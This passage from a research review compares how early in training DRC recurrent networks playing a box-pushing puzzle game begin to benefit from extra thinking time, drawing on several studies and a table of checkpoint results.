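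The two studies therefore agree that the benefit of extra thinking time appears early in a DRC(3,3)'s training, even though they used different step penalties and inputs. The network learns to solve most unfiltered levels during the same period, so the benefit neither arrives as a separate late stage nor clearly precedes general competence.

For DRC(1,1), Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted the effect of extra thinking time throughout training and described it as similar to that in DRC(3,3), but they didn't say when it first appeared. They also measured it differently, using whichever number of thinking steps worked best instead of always using eight. Choosing the best result afterwards tends to exaggerate a gain, especially a small one, so comparing the two curves isn't a fair test of which network benefits first.

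For the other two configurations, there is only one measurement each, at the end of training:

| Network | When researchers tested it | What the results show about onset |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | Every million steps up to 50 million | Gains emerge within 50 million steps |
| DRC(3,3), replication | Throughout 2 billion steps | Strong effect by 70 million steps |
| DRC(1,1), replication | Throughout 2 billion steps | Similar effect, no onset stated |
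| DRC(9,1) | After 100 million steps | Gains begin by 100 million steps |
| DRC(1,9) | After 100 million steps | Unclear, because the gain is so small |

Even DRC(1,1), the smallest possible DRC, gains from thinking time, so a DRC needs neither a second layer nor a second tick per step to benefit. The earliest known gains come from DRC(3,3), but that may be only because researchers tested it at so many early checkpoints. DRC(9,1) could have started to benefit 20 million steps into training or 90 million.

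No published study appears to compare when these gains begin across different values of D and N, using closely spaced checkpoints. Such a study would also have to separate planning from learning speed. DRC(9,1) learns slowly at first, so it might need more training steps than DRC(3,3) before it benefits from extra thinking time, even if both networks start to benefit at the same solve rate.

In the closest recent work, Anokhin and colleagues used probes to compare the plans of trained two-layer and four-layer networks. They set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted player moves were correct. At the start of an episode, the probes found more of the player's future moves in the four-layer network. The two-layer network caught up over the next few steps, and both networks solved levels about equally well.

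So the shallower network seems to use its first few ordinary moves as thinking time. This works if those moves are harmless, such as walking towards a box, and it could remove the need for a long wait at the start of many levels. But Anokhin and colleagues compared the networks' plans after training, so their result doesn't show whether a two-layer or four-layer network would start planning earlier in training.
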